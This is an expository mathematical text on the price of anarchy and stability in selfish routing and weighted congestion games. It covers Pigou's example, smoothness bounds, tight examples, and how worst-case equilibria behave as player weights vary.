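The figure for a continuum comes from a 1920 example by the economist Arthur Pigou. One unit of traffic chooses between a wide road that always takes 1 hour and a narrow road that takes x hours at load x. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, and drivers ignore the delay they cause each other, so in equilibrium everyone uses the narrow road and the total travel time is 1. If half the traffic took each road, the total would be ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, which gives a ratio of 4/3.

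To see that no affine costs can do worse, let x_e be the equilibrium loads and y_e the optimal ones. At the equilibrium costs, all traffic already uses its cheapest strategies, so

Σ_e x_e c_e(x_e) ≤ Σ_e y_e c_e(x_e).

For c(x) = ax + b, we also have y c(x) ≤ y c(y) + ¼ x c(x), because y(x − y) is at most x²/4. Summing over the resources shows that the equilibrium cost is at most the optimal cost plus a quarter of the equilibrium cost, so it is at most 4/3 of the optimal cost. Cheng and Jiang (2026) note in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* that two parallel roads are also enough to reach the worst case for polynomials of any given degree.

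### A bound for atomic players

The atomic proof follows the same plan. Let s be an equilibrium with loads L_e, and let s* be an optimal profile with loads L*_e. Suppose player i alone switched to its strategy in s*. Its total cost would then be at most

w_i Σ_{e in s*_i} c_e(L_e + w_i).

It could be less, because a resource that the player already uses would keep its load. Since s is an equilibrium, the player's current cost is no higher than this amount. Adding up over all players gives

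C(s) ≤ Σ_e Σ_{i on e in s*} w_i c_e(L_e + w_i).

The player's own weight enters inside the cost function, where the continuum proof has only c_e(L_e). Any player who uses e in the optimal profile has a weight of at most L*_e, so

C(s) ≤ Σ_e L*_e c_e(L_e + L*_e).

The last step is to find numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that

y c(x + y) ≤ λ y c(y) + μ x c(x)

for all loads x and y and every cost function in the game. Then C(s) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s), and the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ). Roughgarden named this a smoothness argument.

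With affine costs, the condition holds if λ ≥ 1 and xy ≤ (λ − 1)y² + μx². This inequality is true for all x and y when 4μ(λ − 1) ≥ 1. Under that constraint, λ/(1 − μ) is smallest at μ = (√5 − 1)/4 ≈ 0.309 and λ = (5 + √5)/4 ≈ 1.809, which gives a bound of (3 + √5)/2.

If all weights equal 1, a player adds exactly 1 to the load, and we only need

y c(x + 1) ≤ λ y c(y) + μ x c(x)

for whole numbers. With affine costs, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 are enough, which gives 5/2. When y = 1 and c(x) = x, for example, the condition becomes (x − 1)(x − 2) ≥ 0. This holds for every whole number but fails at x = 1.5, so the lower figure for equal players relies on their loads being whole numbers.

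The argument considers one possible switch for each player and adds up the results. It does not need a potential function, which tracks every move, so it works for weighted games that don't have one.

### Two games that reach the bounds

Three players of weight 1 are enough to reach 5/2. There are six resources, each with a cost equal to its load, and each player has two strategies:

| Player | Optimal strategy | Equilibrium strategy |
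|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If everyone uses the optimal strategy, each player is alone on two resources, and the total cost is 6. If everyone uses the equilibrium strategy, each A resource has two users and each B resource has one. Each player then pays 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, for a total of 15. Player 1 would also pay 5 after switching to A1 and B1, where the loads would be 3 and 2. The same is true of the other players, so nobody gains by switching.

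With four players of unequal weights, the price of anarchy can reach 2.618. Let φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, so φ² = φ + 1. One-way roads connect three towns, U, V and W. The roads into U are free, and the cost of every other road equals its load. Two players of weight φ start at U, one going to V and the other to W. Two players of weight 1 travel between V and W in opposite directions.

If everyone takes the direct road, the total cost is 2φ² + 2 ≈ 7.24. If everyone goes through the third town, each road out of U has a load of φ + 1 and each road between V and W has a load of φ, so the total cost is about 18.94, which is 2.618 times as high. Going through the third town is an equilibrium because each player's cost per unit of weight is the same on either route, about 4.24 for a heavy player and 2.62 for a light player.

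### Mixed and correlated equilibria

The smoothness inequality holds for every profile s, whether or not s is an equilibrium. Suppose we calculate the cost each player would have after switching alone from s to their strategy in the optimal profile s*. These costs add up to at most λ C(s*) + μ C(s). The inequality therefore also holds on average if s is random.

In a mixed equilibrium, a player's expected cost is no higher than if it always played its strategy from the social optimum. Adding up these conditions gives the same bound on the expected total cost. This argument does not require the players' random choices to be independent, so the bound also covers correlated equilibria, where a common signal may coordinate choices, and the coarse correlated equilibria that many learning rules lead to.

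This matters for weighted games that have only mixed equilibria. In Harks and Klimm's cubic game, the total cost is 259 when players 1 and 2 choose the same letter and 291 when they choose different letters. In equilibrium, each of them chooses either letter with probability 1/2, so the expected total is 275 and the price of anarchy is 275/259, or about 1.06. The worst-case price of anarchy for cubic costs is much higher.

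### How simple the worst cases can be

Bhawalkar, Gairing and Roughgarden, in *Weighted Congestion Games*, proved that the smoothness bound is exact for weighted games under mild conditions. For a given set of cost functions, the bound is the smallest value of λ/(1 − μ) that the inequality allows. If rescaling the load of any function in the set gives another function in the set, some weighted games have a price of anarchy arbitrarily close to this bound. The equilibria in their examples are pure, so the worst case is the same for pure, mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

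For polynomials of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients, the worst case for weighted games is Φ^(d+1), where Φ is the positive solution of (Φ + 1)^d = Φ^(d+1). Aland and coauthors had found this formula earlier, along with one for equal weights. The figures rise steeply with the degree:

| Highest power in the costs | Continuum | Equal weights | Any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 2.5 | 2.618 |
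| 2 | 1.626 | 9.583 | 9.909 |
| 3 | 1.896 | 41.54 | 47.82 |
| 4 | 2.151 | 267.6 | 277.0 |

Weighted games with polynomial costs can come arbitrarily close to the worst case on parallel links, where every player can use every link. Bhawalkar and colleagues arrange the links in levels, each with many more links than the one above. In the optimal profile, each player is alone on a link. In the equilibrium, each player is one level higher, shares a link with several others of the same weight, and would not gain by moving down.

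With affine costs and seven players to a link, k levels of players give a ratio of at least kφ²/(k − 1 + φ²). This bound is about 1.70 for three levels, which require 399 players, and only 2.25 for ten levels, which require about 330 million. The network is simple, but approaching the worst case this way requires an enormous range of weights and costs.

When players have equal weights, parallel links have a provably lower worst case than general games. Caragiannis and coauthors showed that singleton games can approach 5/2 if players have different resources to choose from. Bhawalkar and colleagues found that games in which all players have the same strategies can also approach the general worst case as the number of players grows, if strategies can combine several resources.

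### The expected maximum load

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou began the study of the price of anarchy in 1999 with a different measure of cost. They compared the expected load on the busiest link, adjusted for its capacity, with the lowest maximum load a planner could achieve. Results for this measure cannot be compared with figures such as 2.618.

Suppose m players of weight 1 choose among m identical links, each with a cost equal to its load. In the fully mixed equilibrium, each player chooses a link uniformly at random. A player's expected cost is 1 + (m − 1)/m, so the expected total cost is less than twice the optimum, which puts one player on each link.

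The optimal maximum load is 1, but the expected maximum in this equilibrium is about 5.5 for a thousand players and 8.8 for a million. The expected maximum grows without limit, roughly like ln m/ln ln m. A few crowded links determine the maximum but contribute little to the total. Czumaj and Vöcking proved that the ratio of maximum loads on identical links never grows faster than this, even if the players' weights differ.

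### The best equilibrium

In a continuum with nondecreasing costs, all equilibria have the same total cost, so the price of stability equals the price of anarchy. In an atomic game, equilibria can have different total costs. In the earlier example from Wu and colleagues, two players of weight 1 choose between roads that cost x and 2x. The total cost is 3 in the equilibrium where they use different roads and 4 in the equilibrium where both use the first road. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3 and the price of stability is 1.

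With affine costs, the best equilibrium of a weighted game costs at most twice the optimum. This follows from the affine potential Φ, which is at least half the total cost C. Φ is also at most C, because the squared player weights it adds to L_e² on each resource sum to at most L_e². A profile s that minimises Φ is an equilibrium, and if s* is an optimal profile, then C(s) ≤ 2Φ(s) ≤ 2Φ(s*) ≤ 2C(s*). For equal weights, the highest price of stability is about 1.577.

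The gap between equal and unequal weights is much larger for polynomials of high degree d. With equal weights, the price of stability is at most d + 1. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games*, proved that it grows exponentially with d in weighted games, so even the best equilibrium can be very inefficient. As d increases, their lower bound approaches (Φ/2)^(d+1), where Φ^(d+1) is the worst-case price of anarchy.

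Singleton games show how this happens. Christodoulou and colleagues number the players in order of weight, with each player heavier than the last by a fixed factor, and let player i choose between resources i and i + 1. The costs are set so that player 1 always prefers resource 2. Once player 1 is there, player 2 prefers resource 3, and so on. In the only equilibrium, each player i uses resource i + 1, and the heaviest player is on a resource with a very high cost. For polynomial cost functions of degree 10, the total cost in such games can be about 72 times the optimum, whereas with equal weights the total cost of the best equilibrium is never more than 11 times the optimum.

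These games have no better mixed or correlated equilibrium, because each player is left with only one sensible choice. Approximate equilibria can be better, however. Christodoulou and colleagues show that in any weighted game with polynomial costs of degree d, the optimal profile is itself a (d + 1)-approximate equilibrium.

### How fragile the worst cases are

In both atomic examples that reach the bounds, every player is indifferent between its equilibrium strategy and its optimal one. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that this holds for pure equilibria of equal players whenever a game attains the highest price of anarchy in its class. The result also covers games with tolls if each road's toll depends only on that road's cost function and number of users.

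The smoothness argument helps explain why. Suppose we add up how much each player's cost would rise if it alone switched to its optimal strategy. Hill and colleagues call this sum, divided by the total equilibrium cost, the stability margin S. Without tolls, the left side of the smoothness inequality is then (1 + S)C(s) instead of C(s), and the bound becomes

λ/(1 − μ + S),

or 1 if that is larger. Any positive margin lowers the bound. For equal players with affine costs, it falls from 2.5 to about 2.17 when S is 0.1. Hill and colleagues use linear programming to obtain tighter bounds for some classes of games.

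In the three-player example, player 1 can undo the bad equilibrium by switching to A1 and B1, which leaves its own cost at 5. Player 2 can then lower its cost from 5 to 3 by switching to its optimal strategy, after which player 3 can lower its cost from 6 to 2. The total cost falls from 15 to 6. Hill and colleagues conclude that worst-case equilibria are likely to be rare, and that players may avoid them by randomising among strategies of equal cost.

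However, an equilibrium can be nearly as inefficient even when no player is indifferent about switching. Suppose each B resource in the same game costs 1.1 times its load. In the bad equilibrium, each player's cost is now 5.1 and would rise to 5.2 after switching, so every player strictly prefers to stay. The total cost is 15.3 and the optimum is 6.3, so the ratio is still 2.43.

Small departures from equilibrium can also matter in a continuum. Cheng and Jiang join ten copies of Pigou's network end to end. In equilibrium, everyone takes the ten narrow roads, and each journey takes 10 hours. If each driver instead takes one wide road and nine narrow ones, with a tenth of the traffic on each wide road, every journey takes 9.1 hours. The quickest route, which uses only narrow roads, would then take 9 hours. So if drivers tolerate a route about 1% slower than the quickest, they can all save 9%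 of their equilibrium travel time.

Cheng and Jiang prove that if drivers accept routes that take up to 1 + ε times as long as the quickest, the total cost can differ from its equilibrium value by a fraction of about √(dε) when travel times are polynomials of degree d and ε is small. This tolerance can make traffic better or worse.

### When the atomic ratio approaches the continuum's

The high prices of anarchy in atomic games require players who are large compared with the traffic around them. Cominetti and colleagues prove that as the players' weights approach zero, the price of anarchy and the price of stability both approach the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost in the limiting continuum game. This happens because the loads converge, which makes the expected total costs and the optimal costs converge too.

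On the Wheatstone network, the worst equilibrium costs 4/3 times the optimum for any even number of players. The best equilibrium has one player on the upper route, one on the lower and everyone else on the crossing route. It costs about 1.21 times the optimum with 10 players and 1.32 times with 100, and the ratio approaches 4/3 as the number of players grows.

If players have weight 1 but may be absent, the limit as their probabilities of taking part shrink to zero is a continuum game with different cost functions. With affine costs, the price of anarchy is already at most 4/3 once each player's probability of taking part is at most ¼. For a particular network, the limiting ratio may be higher or lower than with vanishing weights. In the Wheatstone example it is 1 instead of 4/3, and on two parallel roads that cost x and 2, with an expected total load of 1, it is 8/7 instead of 1.

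Heavy traffic can bring the price of anarchy down towards 1. If every road's cost is a constant times x^d, Beckmann's integral is the total cost divided by d + 1, so the non-atomic equilibrium also minimises the total cost. Lower powers of x change this, but they matter less as traffic grows. Wu and colleagues prove that for atomic players and polynomial costs of the same degree, the price of anarchy tends to 1 if the total weight grows without limit and the largest player's share of it tends to zero.

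Both conditions are necessary. Suppose roads cost x and x + 1, and many equal players share a total weight of 1. Everyone takes the first road, and the ratio is 8/7 however small the players are. With a continuum of players and a total load of 10, the ratio is only 1.002. In the game with costs x and 2x, the ratio stays at 4/3 however heavy the traffic is, because each of the two players always controls half of it. If the polynomials have different degrees, Wu and colleagues instead assume that the largest weight itself stays bounded as the total grows.

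There is also evidence that actual traffic is far from the worst case. Monnot and coauthors found that the route choices of commuting students in Singapore were close to optimal.

A particular atomic game can have a lower price of anarchy than its continuum version. In the earlier example with two players of weight 2 and roads that cost x² and 2, both players take the second road at equilibrium, for a total cost of 8. No other assignment costs less, so the price of anarchy is 1. The continuum's equilibrium also costs 8, but a planner could reduce this to about 6.91 by putting a load of 0.82 on the first road, which is impossible with two indivisible players. The continuum's price of anarchy is therefore about 1.16.
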